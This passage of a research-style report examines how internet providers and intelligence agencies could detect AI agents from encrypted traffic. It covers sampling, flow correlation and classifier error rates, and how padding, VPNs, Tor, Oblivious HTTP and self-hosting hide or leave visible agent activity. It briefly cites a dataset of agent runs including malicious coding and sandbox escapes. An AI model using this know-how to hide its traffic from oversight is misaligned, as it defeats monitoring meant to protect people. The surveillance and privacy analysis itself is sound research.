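If a network samples one packet in 1,000, larger exchanges are more likely to appear in its records. *Introducing Large Language Models as the Next Challenging Internet Traffic Source* (2025) measured an average of 7,593 bytes per prompt and response for popular open-source models. That would fill about six packets of 1,500 bytes, so a single question would have a 0.6% chance of having at least one packet sampled. The personal assistant in the tests that Bouazizi analysed exchanged about 530 kB with its model and tools per task, or roughly 350 packets, which gives a 30% chance. In ANT, an average question-answering run exchanged about 10 MB with the model's servers, which gives a chance of over 99%.

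The real chances would be higher, because a streamed answer is sent as many small packets rather than a few full ones. The measurements also come from test set-ups, not an operator's customers. Even so, the calculation suggests that sampling hides an occasional chatbot user much better than it hides a busy agent.

Sampling would leave about six of the question-answering run's 6,400 packets, enough to show that the line contacted the model's address but not what the conversation looked like. The table applies the same sampling rate to the signals described in earlier sections.

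| Signal | What is left after sampling |
|---|---|
| Address of a model service | Survives if the agent sends enough packets |
| Time of day | Survives roughly |
| Total traffic | An estimate, poor for short connections |
| Regular check-ins | Little: a program that exchanges 20 packets every half hour would appear about once a day |
| Bursts and growing uploads | Nothing usable |
| Sizes and timing of streamed tokens | Nothing usable |

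The experiments that identified models and tasks relied mainly on the signals in the last two rows.

Shared addresses also make detection harder. A home router uses network address translation (NAT) to give all the devices behind it a single public address. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of IoT Devices Connected Behind a NAT* (2019) describes an attempt to recognise individual devices from the flow records available after translation, using fields such as the bytes in each direction, the protocol and the duration. To label the training data, the researchers had to record traffic on both sides of the router and match each outgoing flow to the same flow inside the home. A provider can't do that for its customers. Many mobile networks also place several customers behind one address, so an outside observer needs the operator's logs to tell them apart.

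Providers also keep records for only a limited time, which depends on their own needs and on the law. The British government can require them to keep, for up to 12 months, records of the internet services that their customers' devices connect to. The European Union's Court of Justice struck down a general data-retention directive in 2014, and national rules differ. The relevant records may be gone by the time an investigator learns of an agent's attack.

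### Finding devices on 15 million lines

The best evidence of what a provider can do with sampled records concerns smart-home devices. For *A Haystack Full of Needles* (2020), Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues worked with a European provider that had more than 15 million residential lines. They routed traffic from 96 devices by 40 manufacturers, including cameras, speakers, televisions and kettles, through a single home line. The provider's routers sampled this traffic like any other customer's.

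The sampled records for a typical hour included only about 16% of the servers the devices had contacted, but over 75% of the busiest tenth of those servers. Saidi and colleagues therefore ignored packet sizes and timing, and recognised each device by the set of servers it contacted.

Detection required servers that other services didn't use. Of 434 domain names specific to the devices, 217 had their own addresses and 202 shared addresses with unrelated services. The researchers couldn't classify the other 15 at first, but they later classified eight by looking up the servers' certificates. They had to exclude several popular products, including Google Home and Apple TV, because those relied on shared servers.

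The method reported a device only if there was traffic to a set fraction of the device's domains. The table gives the share of devices found when that fraction was 40%. It covers only devices that the method could recognise by manufacturer or product, which excludes those that depended on shared servers.

| Time observed | Devices in use | Idle devices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 72% | 40% |
| 24 hours | 93% | 73% |
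| 72 hours | 96% | 76% |

About 20% of the lines across the provider's whole network showed signs of at least one of the products. The researchers checked for false positives by switching on only a few of their own devices, and the method reported no others. This is limited reassurance, because nobody had a list of the devices in the other 15 million homes.

The same approach should work for model services that have their own addresses. Agents are harder to detect in one way, because their users can switch to another provider, while a smart kettle keeps contacting its manufacturer's servers for as long as it works.

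The study also suggests that a match might reveal little. Amazon's Alexa voice service runs on other companies' fridges and alarm clocks as well as on Amazon's own speakers, so contact with its servers doesn't identify the product. To recognise an Amazon device, Saidi and colleagues had to look for 33 additional domains. Contact with a model's API doesn't identify the program either, since thousands of unrelated programs may call it. The provider could count the lines that call a model, and the base-rate problem would have little effect on that count if model use is common. But the count would include chatbots and scripts as well as agents.

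### What an intelligence agency could add

A signals-intelligence agency may have better records than a provider. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent American agency, reported on surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. According to the board, the National Security Agency (NSA) obtains some communications with the compelled help of companies that run the internet's backbone. The NSA selects them by identifiers such as a target's email address, and at the time it could keep the internet communications it collected this way for about two years.

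In 2015 the British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee reported that GCHQ, the country's signals-intelligence agency, intercepted traffic in bulk on a small percentage of the internet's main links. The committee found that this interception was valuable mainly for information about the communications rather than their content. It also confirmed that the British agencies held large datasets of personal information from other sources.

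The two reports document cable access, long retention and links to other records. Both predate AI agents, so it is an inference that an agency could use these capabilities to find them. An agency that recorded every packet on a tapped link could measure the bursts and growing uploads that sampling destroys. If it kept packet sizes and times for two years, it could train a classifier on a new agent and then search old traffic for it. It could also use linked records to put a name to a suspicious connection or find an innocent explanation for it.

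None of this removes the base-rate problem. An agency that examines more traffic also examines more innocent sessions, and the target may be rarer than one in 10,000. The agency has a greater advantage when it already has a suspect, because searching one person's traffic for an agent raises the base rate. That helps far more than any improvement in the classifier would.

### Matching flows at two points

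When a user reaches a model through a relay, the user's internet provider sees only a connection to the relay, and the model company sees only a connection from it. An agency that taps several links may see both connections and could try to match them by the sizes and timing of their packets, a technique called flow correlation.

Researchers have studied this mainly on Tor, where an observer tries to match a user's connection to the first relay with a connection leaving the last one. According to *RECTor* (2025), an observer can see both connections by running many malicious relays or by controlling infrastructure such as a large network or an internet exchange point, where networks hand traffic to one another.

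Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InstantCoFFEA*, present a recent method. It has four steps:

1. Divide each flow into 11 overlapping windows of time.
2. Use neural networks to turn each window into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar if they come from two ends of the same connection.
3. For each window on the user's side, search an index for the most similar windows on the other side.
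4. Give a pair of flows votes each time it appears in the results, with more weight for a closer match. Report the pair if its votes pass a threshold.

The index removes the computing problem of an earlier method, which compared every flow on one side with every flow on the other, so doubling the number of flows nearly quadrupled the work. With about 200,000 flows on each side, the new method was 14.6 times faster. It also scored 0.96 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

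In that test, however, every flow had a partner. To estimate what a real observer would face, Hong and colleagues simulated Tor's choice of relays, its traffic volumes and the routes between networks. In one case, an observer running relays saw 13,889 flows on the users' side and 36,300 on the other, and only 352 pairs belonged together. The number of possible pairs is

13,889 × 36,300 ≈ 504 million

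so about one pair in 1.4 million was a true match. A method that wrongly accepted just one false pair in a million would report about 500 false matches, more than the number of true ones. At this base rate, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.53. The earlier method scored 0.42.

A score of 0.53 is still useful to an agency that wants leads, and the agency can reduce the number of pairs by starting with one suspect or one minute of traffic. Hong and colleagues assumed that each observer works alone, so agencies that pooled their data might also see more true pairs. An agent's long series of uploads and replies could give the method more to match than a short website visit, but the experiments didn't include agents.

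### Why laboratory scores fall in the field

The error rates in the base-rate calculation come from ANT's controlled recordings. Experience with website fingerprinting suggests they would be higher on a real network.

Song, Mekala and colleagues (2026), in *Redefining Website Fingerprinting Attacks with Multi-Agent LLMs*, paid 30 people to browse 20 modern websites for more than 100 hours in total. They also recorded a scripted browser on the same sites. After a few set tasks, the people could browse freely, and in over 60% of the sessions they spent more than ten minutes scrolling, typing and clicking on a single page. The researchers then tested whether nine classifiers could identify the site from segments of 5,000 packets, without information about when the visit began. Li and colleagues also tested seven of these classifiers on agents.

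| Training data | Test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted browser | Scripted browser | Up to 98.9% |
| People | The same people | 75% to 80% for the best classifiers |
| People | A person not in the training data | About 50% for the best classifiers |
| Scripted browser | People | Mostly below 10% |

Random guessing would be right 5% of the time, so a classifier trained on scripted recordings had learned almost nothing about how people use these sites. More scripted data hardly helped. In a ten-site version of the test, most classifiers stayed below 17% accuracy even with 8,000 scripted recordings per site.

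Song and colleagues then had an AI agent do the browsing. One model, given a role such as a price-conscious shopper, chose what to do next, and another operated the browser. A classifier trained on only 1,000 of these recordings per site correctly identified 60% of people's traffic. Adding the agent's recordings to human ones raised another classifier's accuracy from 50% to 85% when it was tested on a new person's traffic to five sites.

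These agents' traffic resembled that of people more than that of scripts, which could make agents hard to tell from people. The agents had instructions to imitate people, though, so an agent doing an ordinary task may be easier to distinguish.

Moving a classifier to another network can hurt its performance as much as changing the users. *One Task to Rule Them All* (Akbari, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared real TLS traffic from a Czech research network with traffic from the telecoms company Orange in another country. Both recordings dated from October 2021, so the services had no time to change between them. The task was to identify 25 services, such as Facebook and Outlook, without their server names, as an observer would have to do if Encrypted Client Hello hid the names.

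One classifier was 93% accurate on the Czech network but only 23% accurate on Orange's. The best classifier on Orange's network reached 35%, after scoring over 90% on the Czech one. A very simple method, which copied the label of the most similar training example, scored 24%. Akbari and colleagues also found that classifiers transferred worse when they relied on packet directions alone. Deep Fingerprinting uses only directions, so its result on ANT may be especially hard to reproduce on another network.

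Part of the explanation is that classifiers learn shortcuts that work in only one dataset. *Bias in the Shadows* gives the example of timestamps in packet headers, which can identify a mobile app in a particular dataset but stop working when devices randomise them. *SoK* (2025), a review of encrypted-traffic classifiers, describes some studies that train on the encrypted bytes themselves and attribute their success to flaws in the encryption's randomness. That would make the ciphers less secure than cryptographers believe, so a shortcut seems more likely.

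*Shortcut in Generalization* measured how much such clues can affect accuracy. Accuracy was 32 to 33 percentage points higher when every source address in the test data also appeared in the training data than when none did. Hiding addresses and other identifiers reduced that difference to about 8 points.

The same paper tested YaTC and NetMamba, two of ANT's 13 classifiers, on a standard dataset of VPN and ordinary traffic. With a random split, their F1 scores were 78.3% and 72.6%. With a split that put all the flows a computer started into either the training data or the test data, both scores fell to about 23%. The drop was smaller on a malware dataset, from 99% to about 75%.

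In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers that first learn a general representation of traffic. Most performed poorly once the shortcuts were gone. The exception was the researchers' own model, designed to read packet headers, but they questioned whether it was simple enough for practical use.

Masking the addresses in ANT removes one shortcut, but other differences between the laboratory and a real network would remain:

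- **Mixed traffic.** ANT's recordings each contain a single agent, and the people in Song and colleagues' experiment visited one site at a time. A home line carries video, games and updates as well, often from several devices at once.
- **Changing services.** A software update can make a classifier out of date, as the change to Codex's uploads showed.
- **Unknown classes.** Song and colleagues added 40 unfamiliar websites to one test, and accuracy fell by 5% to 8% for classifiers trained on people alone. They had reduced the unfamiliar traffic to the size of a single known site, however. On a provider's network, it would make up nearly everything.

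Suppose these differences halved Deep Fingerprinting's recall and doubled its false-positive rate, a mild decline compared with those in the experiments above. If one session in 10,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 0.8% to 0.2%.

### Traffic analysis as a first filter

A detector with a precision below 1% can still be worth using if the next check is cheap. Written in terms of odds, Bayes' rule becomes

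odds after an alarm = odds before × r/f

For Deep Fingerprinting, r/f is 0.85/0.011, or about 77, so an alarm raises the odds that a session is harmful from one in 10,000 to about one in 130. A provider couldn't reasonably cut off a customer on that basis, but it could automatically check the flagged sessions and ignore the other 99% of sessions.

Security teams already work this way. For example, the campus system built by Zhang, Dong and colleagues used regular timing as one step in choosing cases for human analysts.

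Research on home devices suggests how much a second kind of evidence can help. The thesis *Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (2023) used nine million flow records from 26 devices behind a home router. A model based on flow statistics was 96% accurate on average, and one based on the cloud services the devices contacted was 92% accurate. Combining the two removed 75% of the false positives, but also 7% of the true positives. If the same improvement applied to harmful agents, the odds that an alarm was correct would be 3.7 times higher, and precision in the main example would rise from 0.8% to nearly 3%. The experiment covered only one emulated home, and according to the thesis, collecting labelled data for thousands of real homes would be impractical.

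Evidence from outside the network could help much more. Suppose a hospital reports an attack on its website, and the provider finds that 200 of its customers connected to the site during the hour of the attack. If one of them was responsible, the base rate is one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. At Deep Fingerprinting's laboratory error rates, the classifier would probably flag the right customer and about two innocent ones. Investigators could then look for confirmation in the hospital's logs, the model company's account records or the suspect's computer.

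The second check has to add new information. Another classifier that reads the same packets may well make the same mistakes, and multiplying the odds again would then exaggerate the evidence. Records of which program opened a connection, or of what the agent asked the model to do, are better because they come from a different source.

The first filter also limits what later checks can find. If a provider's first filter were one of the four classifiers that missed all of ANT's malicious coding and sandbox escapes, investigators would never see such runs.

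## How much do padding, VPNs and proxies hide?

Padding can hide the lengths of streamed tokens with fairly little overhead, but observers can usually still see the number and timing of packets, as well as an agent's uploads to its model. VPNs and other relays hide the destination from observers on the user's side, but whoever runs the relay can then see some or all of what those observers would have seen. Neither method replaces the other, because a padded answer from OpenAI still comes from OpenAI's address, and a relay can pass on the sizes and timing of packets almost unchanged.

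### Random padding

The simplest fix adds a random amount of meaningless text to each message. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how the company did this in March 2024, after the researchers who discovered the token-length leak contacted it. Each message in Cloudflare's streams is a short record with labelled fields. Cloudflare added a field called "p", which holds a string of random length, and customers didn't have to change their software.

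Cloudflare's sample shows the start of an answer about Portugal. The lengths below are in bytes and leave out the fixed overhead, which an observer can subtract.

| Text | Length of text | Padding | Length the observer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "portugal" | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| " is" | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| " a" | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| " southern" | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| " European" | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| " country" | 8 | 15 | 23 |
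| " located" | 8 | 35 | 43 |

The message with " southern" is now the shortest, and the one with " a" is nearly three times as long. But there are still seven messages, and padding doesn't change when they arrive.

Random padding also averages out over a long answer. If the padding is equally likely to be any whole number of bytes from 0 to D, its standard deviation is

√(D(D + 2) / 12)

For D = 48 this is about 14 bytes. Most English tokens differ in length by only a few bytes, so a single message reveals very little about its token. Over 200 tokens, the padding adds 4,800 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 200. An observer who subtracts 4,800 from the total can estimate the length of a 900-character answer to within 200 characters about two times in three. Counting the messages gives a better estimate, because 200 English tokens are usually around 900 characters long.

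Random padding is therefore a good defence against someone who wants to reconstruct the words. It is weaker against a classifier, which can also use the length of the answer, the model's speed and the pauses.

### Fixed-size padding

A service can instead pad every packet to the same size. Wei and colleagues tested both kinds of padding on their attack, which identifies which of 50 medical questions a user asked from the traces speculative decoding leaves in the traffic. The table shows the attack's accuracy against three speculative decoding techniques. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. LADE guesses the next tokens from phrases that have already come up, BiLD uses a smaller model, and REST searches a store of old conversations.

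| Padding per packet | LADE | BiLD | REST | Size compared with the unpadded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% | 1 |
| Random, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 26.8% | 90.4% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Random, up to 24 bytes | 8.4% | 5.2% | 48.0% | 3.1 to 4.6 times |
| Random, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5.1 to 8.2 times |
| Fixed size of 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | About 230 times |

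Fixed-size padding stopped the attack, but its reported 230-fold increase compares the padded packet with the text alone, so it overstates how much the whole stream grows. Wei and colleagues left out the labels that surround each token because their size varies between services. In the chat tests that Bouazizi analysed, a streamed token with its labels took up roughly 400 bytes. At that size, fixed-size padding would make the stream about three and a half times as large, and random padding of up to 48 bytes would add only around 6%.

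The padding has to cover the whole packet, because packets also vary in how many tokens they contain. At a low temperature, padding each token instead still let the attack identify the question 40% to 50% of the time with LADE and about 80% of the time with BiLD.

Zhang and colleagues, who built the NETECHO attack, reached a similar result by simulating padding. With padding, their topic classifier was only as accurate as it had been using just the number of tokens arriving together. For DeepSeek's chatbot, which sends one token per packet but releases several packets in quick succession, accuracy fell from 98% to 73% on medical topics and from 93% to 55% on legal ones. For GPT-4o's API, it fell to 10% or 11%, no better than guessing among ten topics. How well padding works therefore depends on what else the service leaks.

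### Grouping tokens

Grouping hides individual lengths by combining several tokens in one message. When Wei and colleagues combined the output of 20 successive model steps, accuracy fell to as little as 9.2% for LADE and 11.2% for BiLD, but only to 52% for REST.

Grouping adds no traffic, but the reader has to wait. If each step takes 0.05 seconds, a group of 20 steps appears once a second. The delay affects an agent much less, because it generally can't run a tool until the model has finished writing the command.

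McDonald and Bar Or tested grouping against Whisper Leak, their attack that detects a chosen topic. They simulated it by merging packets in their recordings, and judge that groups of five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was an exception they couldn't explain, with the attack's score falling only from 98.2% to 94.8%. The simulation may also overstate how well grouping works in general, since the attack worked well on Alibaba's models even though they already grouped their tokens.

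### Dummy packets

Besides padding and grouping real messages, a service can insert fake ones, which obscures the number and timing of messages without delaying the text.

McDonald and Bar Or simulated this too. They inserted fake messages of realistic sizes at random intervals, on average half as long as the usual gap between real messages. This typically doubled or tripled the traffic. The table shows how well the attack then did using packet sizes alone or timing alone.

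| Model and provider | Sizes, before | Sizes, after | Timing, before | Timing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 95.3% | 88.6% | 64.4% | 64.6% |
| Grok 3 mini (xAI) | 90.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (Microsoft) | 87.8% | 70.8% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 81.0% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

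The fake messages affected sizes much more than timing. They had almost no effect on Gemini, which already sent about 55 tokens per message.

Zhang and colleagues inserted copies of real packets at random places. These are the results for ten legal topics:

| Dummy packets added | DeepSeek's API | Chatbot built on GPT-4o | Chatbot on a vLLM server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.4% | 92.5% | 81.7% |
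| 20% | 93.9% | 89.9% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 90.1% | 17.2% |
| 100% | 12.2% | 38.6% | 13.0% |

They conclude that adding up to 20% dummy packets had little effect, lowering accuracy by an average of two percentage points. That average includes one large fall, from about 92% to 30%, for medical topics on the vLLM server. The sudden drops in accuracy at 50% dummy packets may be due more to these classifiers than to the traffic. An observer who knew that a service used dummy packets could train a new classifier on its traffic and might recover some of the lost accuracy.

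### Constant-rate sending

The strongest way to hide the shape of traffic is to send packets of equal size at equal intervals, and fill them with meaningless bytes when there is no real data to send. Suppose an agent and its model each send 1,000 bytes every 0.05 seconds. An observer would then see 20 kB a second in each direction, whether the agent is working or idle.

An agent would face long delays and a lot of extra traffic because its uploads are large and irregular. A request of 138 kB would take about seven seconds to send at this rate, and a connection open all day would carry around 1.7 GB each way. Sending five times as fast would cut the wait to 1.4 seconds but raise the daily total to 8.6 GB each way. The agent could reduce traffic by opening the connection only when it has work to do, but the observer would see when it worked and for how long.

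McDonald and Bar Or describe one compromise, NetShaper, which adjusts the size and timing of traffic at regular intervals. It offers differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an observer can learn, and its operator can loosen that limit to reduce the extra traffic. Wei and colleagues suggest another compromise, in which a service could spread the tokens from one step over the time until the next, and carry some over when there are too many. They leave this for others to develop.

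Delays can also create new signals, as *Mirage* explains. It addresses a different leak, in which a server answers sooner if it can reuse its computation from an earlier prompt. If the server tries to hide this by holding back only the first token, the tokens that follow accumulate and arrive in a burst. For example, about 15 more tokens accumulate during a 0.3-second delay if the model writes one every 0.02 seconds. *Mirage* instead delays the whole stream by the same amount, which hides the reuse but preserves the gaps between tokens that Alhazbi and colleagues used to identify models.

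### Which companies protect their streams

By November 2025, several companies had deployed some form of protection. The first five rows come from Cloudflare, McDonald and Bar Or, and Microsoft's announcement of the Whisper Leak attack. The last two are based on what Zhang and colleagues observed in 2025.

| Company | Protection | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Random padding, in a field called "p" | March 2024 |
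| OpenAI | Random padding, in a field called "obfuscation" | August 2025 |
| xAI | A fix whose method the announcement doesn't describe | August 2025 |
| Mistral | A field called "p", with a similar effect to OpenAI's | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | The same kind of field as OpenAI's, for models on its Azure cloud | October 2025 |
| Anthropic and Google | Grouping and padding on their own chat websites; grouping in their APIs | Not stated |
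| DeepSeek | None on its chat website; one to three tokens per packet in its API | Not stated |

A company can change its streams at any time, so this list may not match the services of late 2026. McDonald and Bar Or recorded padded streams from Azure, so Cloudflare wasn't the only company to pad an API.

Those recordings are the best test of a fix in actual use. McDonald and Bar Or collected new traffic from GPT-4o mini on Azure, with and without the padding. The attack scored 97.5% without it and 92.9% with it. (These scores aren't comparable with those in their main experiment, where the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on this model before the fix. The new test used different data and didn't rebalance the two classes.)

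Microsoft says that the padding reduced the attack to a level it no longer considers a practical risk, although the score fell by only 4.6 points. Microsoft could be right, because a modest fall in the score can make the attack useless for finding rare conversations. In the main experiment, GPT-4o mini's score was only about five points lower through Microsoft than through OpenAI, but the projected precision at 20% recall was 1.5% instead of 100%. McDonald and Bar Or don't report that projection for the padded traffic, and they work for Microsoft, so an independent test would be valuable.

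The main gap for agents is that these fixes protect only the streamed reply. An agent's request is a separate upload, and none of the padding fields changes its size. In tests by Pouryousef and colleagues, request size was the best clue to an agent team's task. The history in each request grows by kilobytes at every step, so a defence would have to add kilobytes to each request to hide it.

Even perfect padding in both directions would leave the timing of the work visible, and that was enough to identify the team's task more than half the time. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that padding packets wouldn't by itself hide what agents are doing. They didn't test padding or any other network defence, but their result without size measurements probably shows roughly how well padding could work at best.

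### Hiding the destination

A relay changes who knows that the user is calling a model. The table shows the position if nobody shares information with anybody else.

| Route | What the internet provider sees | What the model company sees | Who gains a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | An encrypted tunnel to the VPN company | The VPN's address; the content and the account | The VPN company, which sees the user's address and all destinations |
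| Oblivious HTTP | A connection to the relay | The content, but not the user's address | The relay, which sees the user's address but not the content |
| Tor | A connection to the first Tor relay | The last relay's address; the content and any account | The first relay, which sees the user's address, and the last, which sees the destination |
| Company gateway | Calls from the company's gateway, often many employees' together | The company's account and the content | The employer or gateway company, which can read prompts and answers |
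| Model aggregator | A connection to the aggregator | The aggregator as its customer; the content | The aggregator, which can read prompts and answers and knows the user's account |

The model company can read the prompts in every row, because the model has to process them. If the agent logs in with the user's own account or secret key, the company also knows which customer is calling, whatever address the request comes from.

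### VPNs

A VPN puts each packet inside another one addressed to the VPN's server, so the internet provider can no longer see the model company's address. Normally, it can't see the DNS lookup or the server name either. Encrypted DNS and Encrypted Client Hello hide less, because they leave the destination's address visible.

A VPN hides little of the traffic's shape because it adds a nearly constant number of bytes to each packet, which preserves differences in size. WireGuard, a widely used VPN protocol, also rounds packets up to a multiple of 16 bytes. This makes a four-letter token harder to distinguish from a six-letter one but does almost nothing to disguise a 100 kB upload.

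Alhazbi and colleagues found that a VPN made models harder to fingerprint but left most of the fingerprint intact. However, their test used traffic already known to come from one of ten models. An internet provider would first have to notice that a VPN tunnel contained model traffic, and a tunnel from a home computer may also carry video calls, updates and web pages.

Microsoft suggests a VPN to people worried about Whisper Leak. A VPN would make it hard for someone on the same wireless network to pick out the chatbot's packets, but the VPN company or its internet provider could still record the stream after it left the tunnel and run the same attack.

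### Oblivious HTTP

Oblivious HTTP, which became an internet standard in 2024, divides a VPN company's knowledge between two organisations:

1. The user's program encrypts a request with the public key of a gateway, which works with the service that will answer.
2. It sends the encrypted request to a relay that a different organisation runs.
3. The relay forwards the request from its own address.
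4. The gateway decrypts the request and passes it to the service. The answer returns by the same route, encrypted so that the relay can't read it.

The relay can identify the user, but only the gateway can read the request. The gateway can link the request to the user only if the relay cooperates or the request itself identifies the user. This is a serious limitation for agents, because commercial APIs normally require a key that belongs to a paying customer.

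The original Oblivious HTTP standard encrypts each answer as a single message, which prevents streaming. An extension divides the answer into pieces so that the program can start reading earlier, but the relay and the user's internet provider can then see the size and timing of each piece. Oblivious HTTP therefore needs padding to hide the shape of a stream as well as the user's address. Zhang and colleagues mention it as one part of a future set of standard protections, similar to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for running AI requests on its own servers.

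### Tor

Tor sends traffic through three relays, and no single relay sees both the user and the destination. The internet provider can usually recognise the connection as Tor, because Tor publishes lists of its ordinary relays. The model company can recognise the last relay in the same way and may refuse the connection.

Tor pads traffic into equal-sized cells that each hold about 500 bytes of data. A streamed token with 400 bytes of labels usually fits into one cell, which hides the token's length. But a 48 kB request fills about 96 cells and a 58 kB request about 116, so an observer could still see an agent's history growing. Website fingerprinting has succeeded against Tor in the laboratory, which also suggests that Tor would hide an agent's destination better than the rhythm of its traffic.

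### Gateways and aggregators

A company gateway collects model calls from many employees and forwards them from one place, so an observer outside the company may find it hard to tell one employee's agent from another's. The employer can record the full text of every call at the gateway, which is more than any network observer could infer. If another company runs the gateway, that company can read the calls too.

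Cloudflare's AI Gateway combines a relay with padding. It forwards requests to models from many companies and pads the streamed replies, even if the model company doesn't. The customer's internet provider sees a padded stream from Cloudflare instead of a stream from the model company. This padding covers only the connection between Cloudflare and its customer. Between the model company and Cloudflare, the reply has only whatever protection the model company gave it.

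An aggregator also hides which company's model is answering, though its own name still suggests a model call.

Gateways and aggregators carry only the model calls. If an agent on a laptop uses an aggregator and then fetches a web page, the page normally travels directly from the website to the laptop. The internet provider would see traffic to the aggregator, a connection to the website, and then more traffic to the aggregator, so it could still see the agent's loop. A VPN that covers the whole machine puts all of this traffic into one tunnel. An observer who can record traffic on both sides of any relay could try flow correlation.

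### Protection as evidence

Using one of these protections is weak evidence that somebody has something to hide. Cloudflare turned on padding for all its customers automatically, so a padded stream reveals nothing about the person receiving it. Companies use gateways to control spending and protect their data, and many require staff to connect through a VPN.

Suppose 30% of an internet provider's ordinary customers use a VPN, compared with 60% of customers who run harmful agents. Seeing a VPN would double the odds that a customer is running a harmful agent, for example from one in 10,000 to one in 5,000. A provider that treated VPN use as suspicious would flag about 30% of its customers.

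## What remains visible when the model runs on private or rented machines?

Running a model privately hides the model calls from an internet provider only if the agent and the model are on the same machine or in the same building. If the model runs elsewhere, the calls still cross the internet, but they go to an address that probably isn't on any list of AI services. Most agents' tools still use the network in either case, and the names of the sites they contact can reveal roughly what the user asked.

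### Where the model calls go

Suppose someone stops using a model company's service and runs an open-weight model instead. What their internet provider can still see depends on where they put the agent and the model:

| Arrangement | Model calls | Tool traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and model on one machine at home | Stay inside the machine | Leaves from the home |
| Agent at home, model on a private server elsewhere | Cross the internet to an unlisted address | Leaves from the home |
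| Agent at home, model on a rented cloud machine | Cross the internet to one of the cloud company's addresses | Leaves from the home |
| Agent and model on the same rented machine | Stay inside the machine | Leaves from the cloud |

In the first arrangement, the provider can no longer see the model's address, the growing uploads or the streamed replies. The model still has to reach the machine, though, and a model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 GB at two bytes per parameter. The provider might notice a download of that size from Hugging Face, but the download could just as well be a dataset. It may also have happened months earlier, and it doesn't show that anyone ran the model.

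When a model runs on a private server elsewhere, the provider can still see the shape of the traffic, but the server's address no longer identifies an AI service. Pouryousef and colleagues ran all their models on their own server, so their results show that self-hosted models have recognisable fingerprints. Private servers may leak more information than commercial ones because their owners have to add padding themselves. Without an identifying address, however, it is hard for the provider to know which connections to examine.

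A rented machine's address belongs to the cloud company, which may also host shops, games and office software. If the agent runs there too, the cloud company can observe it better than the provider can.

### What the tools still send

An agent with a local model still needs the network to search the web, fetch pages, download code or use an outside service such as a calendar. Self-hosting can increase this traffic because the agent has to contact a search service itself, whereas Claude Code and Codex can leave web searches to the model company's servers. Some agents use Tavily, a search service for AI programs. A lookup of Tavily's domain name would be a reasonable clue that an agent is running, although an ordinary script can also use the service.

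Code downloads are less distinctive, since agents and human developers fetch packages from the same index. An agent that works only on local files and already has the packages it needs may produce no traffic. The tests on ANT without model calls showed that tool traffic, when there is any, can be informative by itself.

The companies that run these outside services learn more than the network observer does, because they receive the requests in readable form. *Shadow Data in Tool Calls* (Shabista, Gupta and Raunak, 2026), a five-minute talk at the USENIX PEPR conference in June 2026, gave the example of a local agent that answers "What's the weather at my doctor's office?" by sending the exact coordinates to a weather service. Preliminary tests of a prototype smart-home agent suggested that most of its tool calls included personal or sensitive details. The abstract gives no counts, so this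 is a plausible warning rather than a measurement. It also concerns what the tools' operators can see, whereas an internet provider would see only an encrypted connection to the weather service.

### Guessing the question from the sites

Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, 2025) tested how much a provider could learn from the tools' traffic alone. They studied research agents, which split a question into searches, read many pages and write a report. Their observer sees site names, the order and time of visits, and the amount of data, but no page addresses or content. They assume the user has no VPN and that neither encrypted DNS nor Encrypted Client Hello hides the site names.

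The questions came from three public collections used in research on search engines. For each question, the researchers recorded which sites the agent visited. They then gave GPT-4o five lists of sites, each paired with the question that produced it, and asked it to write the question behind a new list. They tested this on 20 questions from each collection. GPT Researcher, the open-source agent in the main experiment, visited an average of 65 to 78 domains per question.

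The main result is that the attack recovers "over 73%" of the functional and domain knowledge in the prompts. This figure is based on GPT-4's comparison of each guess with the real question, which it scored from 0 to 1 on several measures, such as whether both had the same purpose and called for the same kind of source. It is not the percentage of words recovered or of guesses that were right. Jeong and colleagues would count the attack as successful if the user asked for a comparison of Italy's and Spain's digital nomad visas and the attack produced a question about work visas in southern Europe.

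The table shows average scores for the collection in the main experiment. Unless a row says otherwise, the agent used GPT-4 models.

| What the observer received | Same purpose | Same kind of source | Same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.770 | 0.735 | 0.520 |
| All domains, agent using open models | 0.735 | 0.745 | 0.520 |
| All domains and the timing | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.525 |
| 40% of the domains | 0.765 | 0.700 | 0.515 |
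| 10% of the domains | 0.610 | 0.555 | 0.395 |
| 2% of the domains | 0.345 | 0.410 | 0.275 |
| Full page addresses | 0.810 | 0.805 | 0.620 |

The second row is the most relevant to self-hosting. Replacing GPT-4 with open models (DeepSeek-V3 and models from Mistral) hardly changed the scores, because the agent still had to visit the sites. DeepSeek-V3 is far too large to run on a laptop, but the agent would visit much the same sites wherever the model ran.

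Timing didn't help consistently, so nearly all the information came from the domain names. Even with 2% of the domains, which is only one or two sites, the guesses scored 0.410 for the kind of source (second-to-last row), so a score of 0.735 is less impressive than it sounds. On another of the three collections, the same attack scored only 0.585 for purpose and 0.615 for source.

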